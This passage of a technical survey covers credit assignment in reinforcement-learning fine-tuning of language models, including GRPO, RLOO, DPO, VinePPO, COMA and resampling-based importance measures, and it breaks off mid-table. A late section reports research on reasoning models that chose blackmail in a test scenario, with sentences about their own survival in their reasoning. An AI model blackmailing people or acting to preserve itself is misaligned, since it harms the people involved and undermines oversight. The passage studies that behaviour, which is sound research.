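Comparing complete responses avoids the problems with blanks and fragments because the reward model or verifier scores only finished text. The baseline is the model's ordinary response to the same prompt, which can mean its most likely answer, the average result of several answers, or an earlier version's answer. These can differ widely. For example, a model that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts may still fail when it always picks the most likely next token, if one wrong approach is more common than any single correct one.

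### The most likely response

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, have the policy answer each prompt x twice. It samples one response y as usual and writes a second, ȳ, by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Every token of y then gets the credit

r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ)

where r is the reward. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response as a whole, because a likely first word can lead into less likely text. Still, ȳ depends only on the prompt and the current policy, so subtracting its reward leaves the expected update unchanged.

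ReMax was an attempt to remove PPO's value function, which took up about half of the training memory. On a dialogue task with Llama2-7B, ReMax reached the same reward as PPO (5.13) in about half the time. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4 preferred ReMax's answers to PPO's 63.6% of the time. However, ReMax's responses on the dialogue task averaged 178 tokens, compared with 132 for PPO, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. ReMax still serves as a comparison method, for example in *SPPO* (2026).

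With a verifier, the greedy response scores either 0 or 1. If it is right, other right responses get zero credit, so the policy learns only from wrong ones. If it is wrong, the policy learns only from right ones.

### The average of several responses

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, sample k responses to each prompt and compare each one with the average of the others:

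Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

This is RLOO, a leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. RLOO treats the whole response as a single action because the reward arrives only at the end. In tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, it outperformed PPO and DPO (discussed below) on summaries and dialogue. They concluded that modelling partial responses was unnecessary for this kind of training, but they did not test long chains of reasoning.

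*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which includes each response in its own average. It takes the average reward μ of all G responses in the group and also divides by their standard deviation σ, a measure of how far the rewards spread around μ:

(Rᵢ − μ) / σ

The table applies these formulas to two groups of four responses.

| Reference | Credits when the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 | Credits when the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0 |
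|---|---|---|
| Greedy response, if right | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 0, −1, −1, −1 |
| Greedy response, if wrong | +1, +1, 0, 0 | +1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average of the other three | +0.67, +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | +1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
| Average of all four | +0.50, +0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Average of all four, then division by σ | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

A right response raises its own group's average, which lowers its credit. In the second group, the right response gets 0.75 instead of 1, and the wrong responses shrink by the same proportion, from −0.33 to −0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the general rule that including a response in its own average multiplies every credit by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. This factor is 75% for a group of four and 98% for the 64 responses per question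 in *DeepSeekMath*. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. The optimal token baseline can't be corrected this simply, because its weights differ between responses.

### Dividing by the spread

Division by σ does more than change the scale, because σ differs between prompts. If k of G responses are right and rewards are 0 or 1, σ = √(k(G − k))/G. This gives 0.50 for the first group in the table and 0.43 for the second. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update for one prompt is

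σ × (average gradient of the right responses − average gradient of the wrong ones)

Without the division by σ, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ. The second group then gets 0.19, which is 75% of the first group's 0.25. With the division, it gets 87% as much as the first group. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, says that GRPO responds most strongly to prompts that are almost decided and only weakly to contested ones. This is true of individual credits but not of whole groups. If seven of eight responses are right, the wrong one gets a credit of −2.65, compared with −1 in an even split. But each right one gets only +0.38, and the multiplier for the whole group is 0.33, versus 0.50 for an even split.

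The division also changes what training maximises. For large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt, while the version without the division maximises the average of p. Under GRPO, a small gain in p counts about 2.3 times as much at p = 0.05 or 0.95 as at p = 0.5.

Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems for which they had a Llama model's success rates. For large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 13.9% of the total update without dividing by σ and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, dividing by σ raised their share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

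The extra weight can help with hard problems. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But σ is never more than 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update, and larger steps may explain some of this gain. The simulation also had no language model. Each prompt had its own adjustable success rate, so learning one prompt could not affect success on another.

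*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed removing the division, in a version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). This version also removed a second division, by the length of each response. Under the original formula, a wrong response with a credit of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore favors longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, while preserving accuracy.

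### Groups with equal scores

If all four responses are right, their average score is 1 and each gets zero credit. Each also gets zero credit if all four are wrong. In both cases the scores don't distinguish the responses, and GRPO's formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the group contributes no update.

If each response has probability p of being correct, all G responses in a group receive the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, this is below 1% when p = 0.5 but about 66% when p = 0.05. On average across Bay and Yearick's mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would have equal scores. On 11.2% of the problems, the Llama model's 64 recorded attempts were either all correct or all wrong.

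*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the effect in training with eight responses per prompt. The prompts it labelled hardest produced a usable update on 2.14 steps per run on average, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. A prompt can therefore look unlearnable partly because the policy has had few chances to learn from it.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose responses all have the same score and samples new groups to replace them. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this improved results on the hardest prompts fastest but required 3.5 times as many samples. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that the remaining credits are biased estimates of the advantage, and that dividing by σ does not remove the bias. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 90% of the time and writes four responses. A right response should get an average leave-one-out credit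 of 0.10. If we exclude groups in which all four are right, the other three responses in a right response's group have an average score of only 0.63, so its average credit rises to 0.37. For any one prompt, though, discarding groups with equal scores changes the size of the average update but not its direction, since those groups would have added zero.

### How one credit per response can sort tokens

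Comparing a whole response with a greedy or group reference gives every token the same credit, even the tokens of a mistake in a response that reaches the right answer. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and one sentence lowers its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1. With a reference of 0.5, that sentence gets −0.5 in nine out of ten responses that contain it and +0.5 in the tenth. The average is −0.4, which is the sentence's advantage. Uniform credit is correct on average, but a batch may contain that sentence only once, which makes the estimate noisy. Sampling new endings from the middle of a response reduces this noise but requires generating more text.

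Cheng and colleagues' cancellation hypothesis is that a batch already does some of this sorting. Using three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, they recorded the probability of every token in a batch just before and just after a single GRPO update. Each batch had eight responses to each of 128 mathematics problems. The proportion of tokens that became more probable was similar in right and wrong responses, so nearly half of all tokens moved against the sign of their response's advantage. This pattern largely disappeared when they masked the wrong responses and trained only on the right ones.

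The explanation is that an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. For a small step, the change for token j is approximately

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η/N) Σₖ Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩

Here η is the step size, N is the number of tokens in the batch, Aₖ is the credit of token k, and ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ measures how closely the gradients of tokens j and k align. This overlap is large mainly when j and k are the same word and the model was unsure of it in both places, because for the same word it is proportional to (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ). This factor is 0.42 for a word with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 in two responses, but only 0.0001 if the probability is 0.99 in both. The overlap lets opposite pushes cancel when a word appears in both right and wrong responses.

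To test this, they left such matching, uncertain tokens out of the update and checked how the probability of another occurrence of the word changed. Including them would have raised that probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

Masking the wrong responses also changed which words the model learned. With the same starting model and batch, training on only the right responses mainly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens. When training included the wrong responses, a larger share of the update went to nouns, verbs and the connecting words of an argument. Formatting occurs in both right and wrong answers, so masking the wrong ones removes the penalty that would cancel its reward.

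Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the tokens that rose were useful. They sampled equal numbers of tokens that had risen and fallen, and used the 256 continuations described earlier to estimate how much better each token was than its alternatives. The average estimate was higher for tokens that rose than for tokens that fell, in both right and wrong responses. In the tests that varied the batch size, the gap was only a few thousandths, far less than the error in a single token's estimate, so it is visible only when averaged over many tokens. The gap grew with larger batches and more responses per prompt. It shrank or reversed when nearly all responses in a batch were right or nearly all were wrong.

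To encourage cancellation, Cheng and colleagues then kept all responses to a prompt in the same update and waited until a batch contained enough right and wrong responses. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose ordinary training had collapsed, and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B. All these experiments used mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to other tasks.

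Cancellation is another reason to prefer a group average to a greedy response. Credits measured against a group average always add up to zero, so a push shared equally by all the responses disappears, but credits measured against a greedy response may not add up to zero. If the greedy response is wrong, ReMax gives credit only to right responses, which is the same as masking the wrong ones for that prompt. Cheng and colleagues did not test ReMax, but their masking results suggest that it would reinforce more formatting in such cases.

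### A frozen model as the reference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the policy's probabilities with those of a frozen model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. It learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. The implicit reward of token yₜ after prefix h is

r̂ₜ = β [log π(yₜ | h) − log π_ref(yₜ | h)]

where π_ref is the frozen model and β controls how closely the policy stays to it. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 gets about +0.07, and one whose probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 gets about −0.07. Training increases the total for the preferred response relative to the total for the rejected one.

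The method uses scores only to choose pairs. Scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 give four pairs of a right and a wrong response, and scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 give three. Equal scores give no pairs, so here too the model learns nothing from them.

Unlike a group average, the log-ratio gives each token its own credit. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q\** that when the policy is optimal for a reward that includes a penalty for moving away from the frozen model, each token's implicit reward equals its actual reward plus the change in continuation value, which is the form of potential-based shaping. To illustrate this, they took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios picked out the changed words and left the other tokens' values much the same. This is a single example, and the log-ratio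 is only an estimate when the policy is not optimal.

### What happens late in training

A group average rises as the policy improves. When the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, a right response gets about +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25 before any division by σ. At 90%, these become +0.10 and −0.90, so each remaining failure gets a large penalty and each success only a small reward. Groups with equal scores also become common, since 43% of groups of eight are entirely right at that rate. If this happens on most prompts, too few wrong responses remain for cancellation to work well.

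If the reference stayed fixed at the original 25%, every right response would still receive +0.75 credit when the policy succeeds 90% of the time. The expected update would be the same, but the mean squared credit would be 0.51 instead of 0.09. Nearly every response would become more likely after the policy wrote it, which is how the policies in Chung and colleagues' experiments settled too early.

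DPO compares the policy with the same frozen model throughout training, so the log-ratio measures the policy's total change since training began. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio over text written by the frozen model is negative whenever the two models differ. If the frozen model was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, as is common, even those responses can get negative implicit rewards while the gap between their rewards and those of the rejected responses widens. A negative value therefore does not show that a token is bad.

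Which tokens receive the most credit also changes during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) weights each token by the size of its log-ratio and by how uncertain the frozen model was at that point, and updates these weights throughout training. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early on were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to a set of instructions, the updated weights raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, while fixed weights reached only 41.2%. However, the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 with updated weights.

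In reinforcement learning, a frozen model is more often used to restrain the policy. The original GRPO subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the frozen model, and this penalty is separate from the group average. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty can dominate late in training and make the policy's updates smaller and smaller. Its solution is to replace the frozen model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, training to the optimum k times with such resets is equivalent to training once with a penalty k times weaker. In its experiments, however, resets led to a much higher true reward than a weaker penalty did, although the reward model's scores were similar.

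Many current set-ups with a verifier use no frozen model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty's purpose is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answer. Cheng and colleagues also train without the penalty. They use eight responses per prompt and average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so each token in a wrong answer is no longer penalized less because the answer is long. *Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty and its resets because the penalty helps keep long training runs stable and the policy's responses varied.

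## Comparing with policy samples and the expected continuation

A group average compares a whole response with what the policy usually achieves from the same prompt. Resampling makes the same comparison partway through. A program cuts the response at some point, gives the policy everything before the cut, lets it write several new endings and scores each one. The average score estimates the continuation value of that prefix. Doing this just before and just after a step gives the step's credit:

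credit ≈ average score of K endings written after the step − average score of K endings written from before it

Because the policy writes something in the step's place, the reference is the expected continuation, and the credit is an estimate of the advantage.

### How many samples a small difference needs

In the example with steps A, B and C, the policy succeeds 70% of the time after B and 76% of the time from the prefix. Suppose we sample one ending after B and one from the prefix. The estimated credit is +1 if only the ending after B succeeds, −1 if only the ending from the prefix succeeds, and 0 otherwise. These results have probabilities of about 0.17, 0.23 and 0.60, so the expected credit is −0.06, which is B's advantage. No single comparison can equal −0.06, and the root-mean-square error is 0.63. Averaging 100 such comparisons reduces this error to 0.063 without changing the expected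 value.

For pass-or-fail outcomes with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of endings needed on each side is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time.

| Step | Credit | Endings needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.14 | 109 |
| B | −0.06 | 855 |
| C | −0.66 | 5 |

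Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of endings needed to detect it. Detecting that B is slightly worse than average takes about 1,700 endings in all, while detecting a blunder like C takes only a few, though the formula is only approximate for such small samples. With nine endings on each side, the estimate for B has a typical error of 0.21 and has the correct sign only about 61% of the time, counting half of all ties as correct.

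How the samples are spread also matters. One could continue a single alternative step many times or draw a new alternative each time. The table shows the typical error in the estimated success rate under the reference, for 100 endings.

| Alternatives drawn | Endings for each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |

Sampling more endings for a single alternative averages out the randomness in how a solution turns out, but not the randomness in which alternative the policy produced. The randomness in the alternative is 0.24 by itself, four times the credit we want to measure.

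### Averaging over an agent's actions

Researchers subtracted an average over alternative actions in work on teams of game-playing agents before they applied the idea to language models. When a team earns one shared reward, each agent's contribution is hard to see. An older method, difference rewards, compares the team's reward with what it would have earned if one agent had taken a fixed default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues object in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) that a good default is often hard to choose. The empty reference for text has the same problem. Difference rewards also require an extra simulation for every agent.

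Their method, COMA, replaces the default with an average over everything the agent might have done, while the other agents' actions stay fixed:

credit = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) Q(s, u with this agent's action changed to u′)

Here, s is the state of the game, u is the list of all agents' actions, and the sum runs over the agent's possible actions u′. The baseline depends on what teammates did but not on the agent's own action, so it does not bias the update. A teammate's lucky move raises both terms, so its effect largely cancels.

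COMA estimates the values of these alternatives without running them. It trains a critic, a network that predicts Q and outputs a value for each of one agent's actions in a single pass. For five agents with ten actions each, the critic needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small battles in the game StarCraft, with 35 training runs for each method. The most informative comparison is with a method that uses a similar critic but subtracts an ordinary continuation value, which also averages over the teammates' actions. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

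| Battle | Hand-written rule | Ordinary value subtracted | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 39 | 47 |

COMA won more often than the other learned method in every battle, although their 95% intervals overlap in three of the four. In the last battle, both did worse than a simple rule under which the units moved into range and attacked one enemy at a time.

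A StarCraft unit has a short list of actions, so COMA can average over all of them. A text has too many possible next sentences to list, but a program can sample them and, unlike in StarCraft, easily return to any earlier point.

### Sampling endings at every step

Kazemnejad and colleagues built VinePPO on this property. It keeps the PPO algorithm but replaces the value network with nine sampled endings at each step boundary. Every token in a step gets the same credit, which is the change in the endings' average score from the start of the step to its end. VinePPO uses these extra endings only to estimate values and does not train the policy on them.

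Kazemnejad and colleagues first checked the accuracy of PPO's value network, treating the estimate from 256 endings per prefix as the true value. The network explained 70% to 90% of the variation in final rewards, which by a standard measure suggests it was well trained. But for most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. It also became less accurate later in a solution. They suggest that it had memorised how solutions begin, which helps less with later steps because those vary too much. The sampled estimates became more accurate later in a solution, because the outcome is closer to settled by then.

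With only nine samples per estimate, far fewer than the sample sizes above, 70% to 90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, compared with at most 65% of the value network's. Nine samples can't give an estimate that close when the true success rate is 0.5, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. Most prefixes must therefore have been nearly certain to succeed or to fail, and nine samples are enough to estimate success rates that extreme.

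Training also doesn't need each credit to be accurate, because the estimates are unbiased for any K and each update averages over 512 responses. For step B, the nine-sample credit has a variance of 0.044, compared with 0.21 for the response's own outcome minus a perfectly known reference. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy each time, and training converged in fewer hours even though each update took longer.

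VinePPO outperformed PPO, GRPO and RLOO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, with both the 1.1-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, even though each update took up to five times as long. With the larger model, it took two thirds of the time, with updates up to twice as long. PPO and VinePPO differ only in how they estimate values, so these results are good evidence that more accurate credit helped. The solutions were short, however, at no more than 1,024 tokens.

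### Sharing samples in longer solutions

A MATH solution has about eight steps, so VinePPO generates about 72 extra endings for each response, which it then discards. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this extra computation in two ways.

For short solutions, the method places segment boundaries based on the policy's uncertainty. A token counts as uncertain if the policy gave it a probability below 0.9, and a new segment begins after every five such tokens. Between uncertain tokens, the next token is nearly determined, so the continuation value hardly changes and sampling there adds little information. Each boundary still gets nine endings, but there are fewer boundaries than in VinePPO. Only the uncertain tokens receive the segment's credit.

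On GSM8K with the 1.1-billion-parameter model, this reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Part of the gain has a simpler source.

| Credit | Updates all tokens | Updates only uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment credit added 9.3 points when both methods updated every token, but only 3.1 when both skipped the near-certain ones. Cutting segments after every two uncertain tokens was marginally better than after every five, while cutting after every hundred was much worse.

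For long solutions, the samples form a tree. The policy generates six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete solutions. A segment's value is the average score of the solutions that contain it, and its credit is this value compared with the average for the segments that branch from the same point. The policy trains on these segments, so little of the sampled text goes unused. The first two layers take about 25,000 tokens, while 216 separate solutions would need about 259,000 to reach the same length. The estimates become noisier towards the end, because an opening's value is averaged over 36 solutions, a middle segment's over six, and a final segment's comes from only one.

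Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with this method and with GRPO, allowing at most 4,096 tokens in training. They then tested both on MATH500 under different length limits.

| Length limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

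The method's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 when the model has enough tokens to finish. The method seems mainly to have taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, with little sign that the model solved problems it couldn't solve before. On AIME 2024, the two methods scored the same at 4K and 32K.

### Comparing messages in a team of models

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use COMA's setting, in which several agents share one reward, but their agents are language models that send each other messages. Their method, C3, treats a whole message as one action. At a chosen point, it draws several alternative messages from the same agent and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times after each. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other messages drawn at that point.

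This credit is unbiased only if the recorded text contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts. Redrawing a random component adds noise but no bias. If something outside the record, such as a web page, has changed, the rerun no longer starts from the same situation.

Chen and colleagues also explain that deleting a message gives a different result because later agents then read an input that the team would rarely or never produce. This shifts the credit of every alternative at that point by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, but credits for different agents are no longer comparable. Drawing more samples does not fix this.

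With n alternatives and B endings shared equally among them, the variance of each credit is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the score after a given message. With 16 endings, this is 0.25σ² for two alternatives, 0.33σ² for four and 0.57σ² for eight. Two alternatives look best, but the formula takes the alternatives as given. With only two, each message has a single competitor, and the luck in which competitor the policy wrote remains.

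The formula has no term for the number of agents, and the measured noise stayed within 10% of its prediction for teams with 2 to 10 decision points. The rankings of alternative messages, however, were less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues generated four endings for each of four alternatives for the team's first message, split the endings into halves, and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives alike. The rank correlation was 0.64 for a two-agent chain, 0.16 for three agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first message affected the result so little that the variance of the alternatives' true values was 0.003, compared with 0.077 in the two-agent chain. To reach the two-agent level of agreement, the ten-agent chain would need on the order of 100 endings per alternative in each half instead of two.

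In the two-agent chain, estimates from four endings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with estimates from a separate set of 16 endings. A critic trained on C3's samples reached 0.29, and training it on up to four times as much data did not close the gap.

In training, one agent wrote a plan and another wrote the solution. C3 drew two plans per problem and four solutions per plan. With a limit of 512 tokens and five runs per method, it scored 82.8% on MATH500. A method that gives the whole exchange one group-based score reached 74.5%, and one with a critic reached 69.3%. On GSM8K, where all three were above 92%, C3 only tied the group-based method. C3 also needed less text, because eight solutions that share two plans require 10 messages instead of 16. With a 2,048-token limit, it used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method, though with only one run each. Chen and colleagues report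 training results only for two-agent teams, where the credits were most reliable.

Generating alternative endings for long tasks still takes many tokens. Agent tasks run from 10 to more than 100 turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, according to Zhang's survey. For the 64-turn software-engineering tasks mentioned earlier, generating nine endings at every turn would take about 38 million tokens, or nearly 290 times the original text.

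### Sentences that the context nearly forces

Researchers studying a model's reasoning can draw more samples per sentence because they examine only a few responses. Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They chose problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, so that the outcome could change. The average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 endings at every sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens per solution.

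One way to measure a sentence's importance is to compare the distributions of answers with and without it using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Unlike credit, KL divergence has no sign, so a sentence that rescues a solution and one that ruins it can have the same importance.

Their first measure, resampling importance, uses everything the model writes in the sentence's place, including paraphrases. Suppose the model writes a certain sentence 98% of the time and then succeeds 80% of the time, but succeeds only 30% of the time when it writes anything else. Its average success rate is 79%, so resampling the sentence lowers the success rate by only one percentage point.

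The second measure, counterfactual importance, keeps only the endings in which the replacement has a different meaning. The same sentence then makes a difference of 0.50. This shows how much depends on the sentence, but only about two in 100 endings would contain a replacement with a different meaning, so the estimate is based on very little data.

A program converts each sentence to a vector and measures how similar the vectors are. Two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the dataset median, which was 0.8. This test is rough because "the length is 12" and "the length is 13" may count as similar even though one of them is wrong.

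Two measures based on attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text, gave modest support to the resampling results. Sentences that received concentrated attention from later text tended to have larger effects under resampling, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Blocking attention to a sentence produced a map of which sentences depend on which, and this map had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the one from resampling.

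### Ideas that come back

Filtering the replacement sentence does not control what the model writes afterwards. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time after stating a plan. If it writes something else instead, it returns to the plan later in 80% of cases and then succeeds 88% of the time. If it never returns to the plan, it succeeds 40% of the time. The overall success rate after a different sentence is therefore about 78%, so the plan seems to add about 12 percentage points. When the comparison includes only texts that never contain the plan, the plan adds 50 points.

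This is why Macar and colleagues resample until a sentence's content stays out of the text. They call the number of attempts the sentence's "resilience". The three measures of importance differ in what they compare the sentence with.

| Measure | Reference | What a low value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling importance | Anything the model writes next | The model would have written the same thing |
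| Counterfactual importance | A next sentence with a different meaning | The idea returns later |
| Importance under full absence | A text that never contains the idea | The idea has little effect |

The blackmail results came from four large reasoning models, with 20 responses per model that ended in blackmail and 100 endings per sentence. Removing sentences about the model's own survival had a negligible effect, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

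The stricter reference can distort credit because it selects texts by what happens after the cut. Endings in which an idea never returns may be shorter or follow a different line of reasoning from the start, and the comparison then counts these differences as effects of the idea. The reference is also unsuitable for training because it depends on later text.

Replacements can also come from outside the policy. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. They had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same kinds of meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. The immediate reactions differed less.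 In the blackmail scenario, the text right after the insertion showed a change of plan for 62% to 65% of the outside sentences and 67% of the model's own. Models apparently often react to an outside sentence and then return to their earlier plan. A test that inserts such sentences can therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. The researchers took 500 responses for each version of a résumé but sampled only one new ending at each sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. One ending gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, but the average over a group can be accurate, much as averaging over a training batch reduces the noise in individual credits. For example, sentences that described the applicant as overqualified reliably pushed the decision towards "no".

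### Replay noise

All these methods assume that a model given the same prefix is in the same state as when it first wrote that prefix. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* measured how far this assumption fails. The experiments used grade-school mathematics problems and looked at tokens where the model was undecided, meaning its first choice was less than about 2.7 times as likely as its second. A token's credit was the success rate after it minus the success rate after the best alternative, measured over four endings each in the main test.

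The test estimated each credit three times with the same random seeds. Two passes resumed from the numerical state saved when the model first wrote the text, and the third fed the text back into the model. The sign of the credit (positive, negative or zero) differed between the saved state and the re-fed text for 33.8% of the 636 tokens with a non-zero estimate in at least one pass. But the two passes from the saved state also disagreed with each other in 15.1% of cases. Across six set-ups, feeding the text back added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Most of these changes were between zero and a non-zero value, and only 3.9% of credits in the main test switched between positive and negative.

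With four endings per estimate, a single ending that turns out differently changes the estimate by 0.25, more than four times the size of step B's credit of −0.06. Most steps have credits even closer to zero, so replay noise can be much larger than an individual token's credit.

The average error was far smaller, at −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to +0.006), which is consistent with no bias. A bias of that size would still be larger than the difference Cheng and colleagues found between rising and falling tokens, where rising tokens were better by a few thousandths. But it would cancel in that comparison if it were the same for both groups.

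Replay noise also adds less to the total error than one might infer from the disagreement rates. The three passes shared random seeds, so without numerical differences they would have matched exactly. A tiny numerical difference can change one token, after which the model writes a different ending, as it would have with a new seed. With four endings on each side, sampling alone gives the credit estimate a typical error of up to 0.35. If replay noise is unbiased, it mostly replaces one random set of endings with another. Training can average this out, but a researcher who picks out individual "critical" tokens cannot. When the test selected tokens with credits of at least 0.5 in absolute value, the sets from saved and re-fed text shared 68% of their combined members, compared with 84% for two passes from the saved state.

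A known fix for the noise is to use software that adds numbers in the same order however it groups the requests. With this software, all three passes gave identical results but ran somewhat more slowly. That check covered one model and ten problems.

### Steps the policy almost always writes

The sentence that the model wrote 98% of the time shows the main limit of the expected continuation as a reference. If p is the probability of a step, its advantage is

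(1 − p) × (success rate after the step − success rate after anything else)

With pass-or-fail rewards, the credit cannot exceed 1 − p. In the example it is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. If the model wrote the sentence 99.9% of the time, the credit would fall to 0.0005, although the solution would depend on the sentence just as much. Detecting even a credit of 0.01 would take about 25,600 endings on each side. COMA's updates also shrink towards zero as the policy settles on one action, and Foerster and colleagues say this makes training more stable.

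For training, a small credit is usually appropriate, since the policy has little left to learn about a step it already writes. If later updates make the step less common, its credit grows again, reaching 0.25 at a probability of 0.5. But someone who shortened solutions by deleting low-credit steps could remove steps that the solutions depend on.

The same formula applies when the policy usually writes a poor step. Suppose it does so 98% of the time, and succeeds 30% of the time after the poor step but 80% of the time after any other step. The poor step gets a credit of −0.01. The rare alternative gets +0.49 and accounts for 98% of the expected update away from the poor step. But a group of eight responses has only about a 15% chance of containing an alternative, so the policy may go through many updates before it samples one.

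## Changing who continues the text and what they know

In resampling, the policy generates both the alternatives to a step and the endings, using only the text that precedes them. A different model can instead finish the text, and the comparison can also use information that became available only after the step.

### Letting another model finish

Suppose a step turns a word problem into an equation. A small model continuing from there solves the problem 20% of the time, compared with 5% after a step that only restates the question. A much stronger model succeeds 99% of the time after either step, because it can write the equation itself. The equation therefore gets 15 percentage points more credit than the restatement when the small model continues, but no extra credit when the strong model does.

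Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call the model that finishes the text the prover. They train the policy π with an "effective reward" for each step:

Q_π(h, a) + α A_μ(h, a)

Q_π is the policy's own average reward after the step. A_μ is the change in prover μ's success rate from before the step to after it, and α is the weight on this change.

If the prover is the policy itself, the second term is the policy's own advantage, so the expected update keeps its direction and grows by a factor of 1 + α. A different prover changes the direction. Although A_μ is a difference between two potentials, the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply, because Setlur and colleagues give each step only its own bonus and none of the later ones. Training therefore favours steps that help the prover, even if the policy can't use them yet.

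This is most useful when the policy rarely succeeds, because its own advantages are close to zero for both good and bad steps. One way to get a somewhat stronger prover is to let the policy write K endings and keep the best. With a perfect verifier, this raises the success rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table applies the formula to the small model above.

| Prover | Success after the equation | Success after the restatement | Difference |
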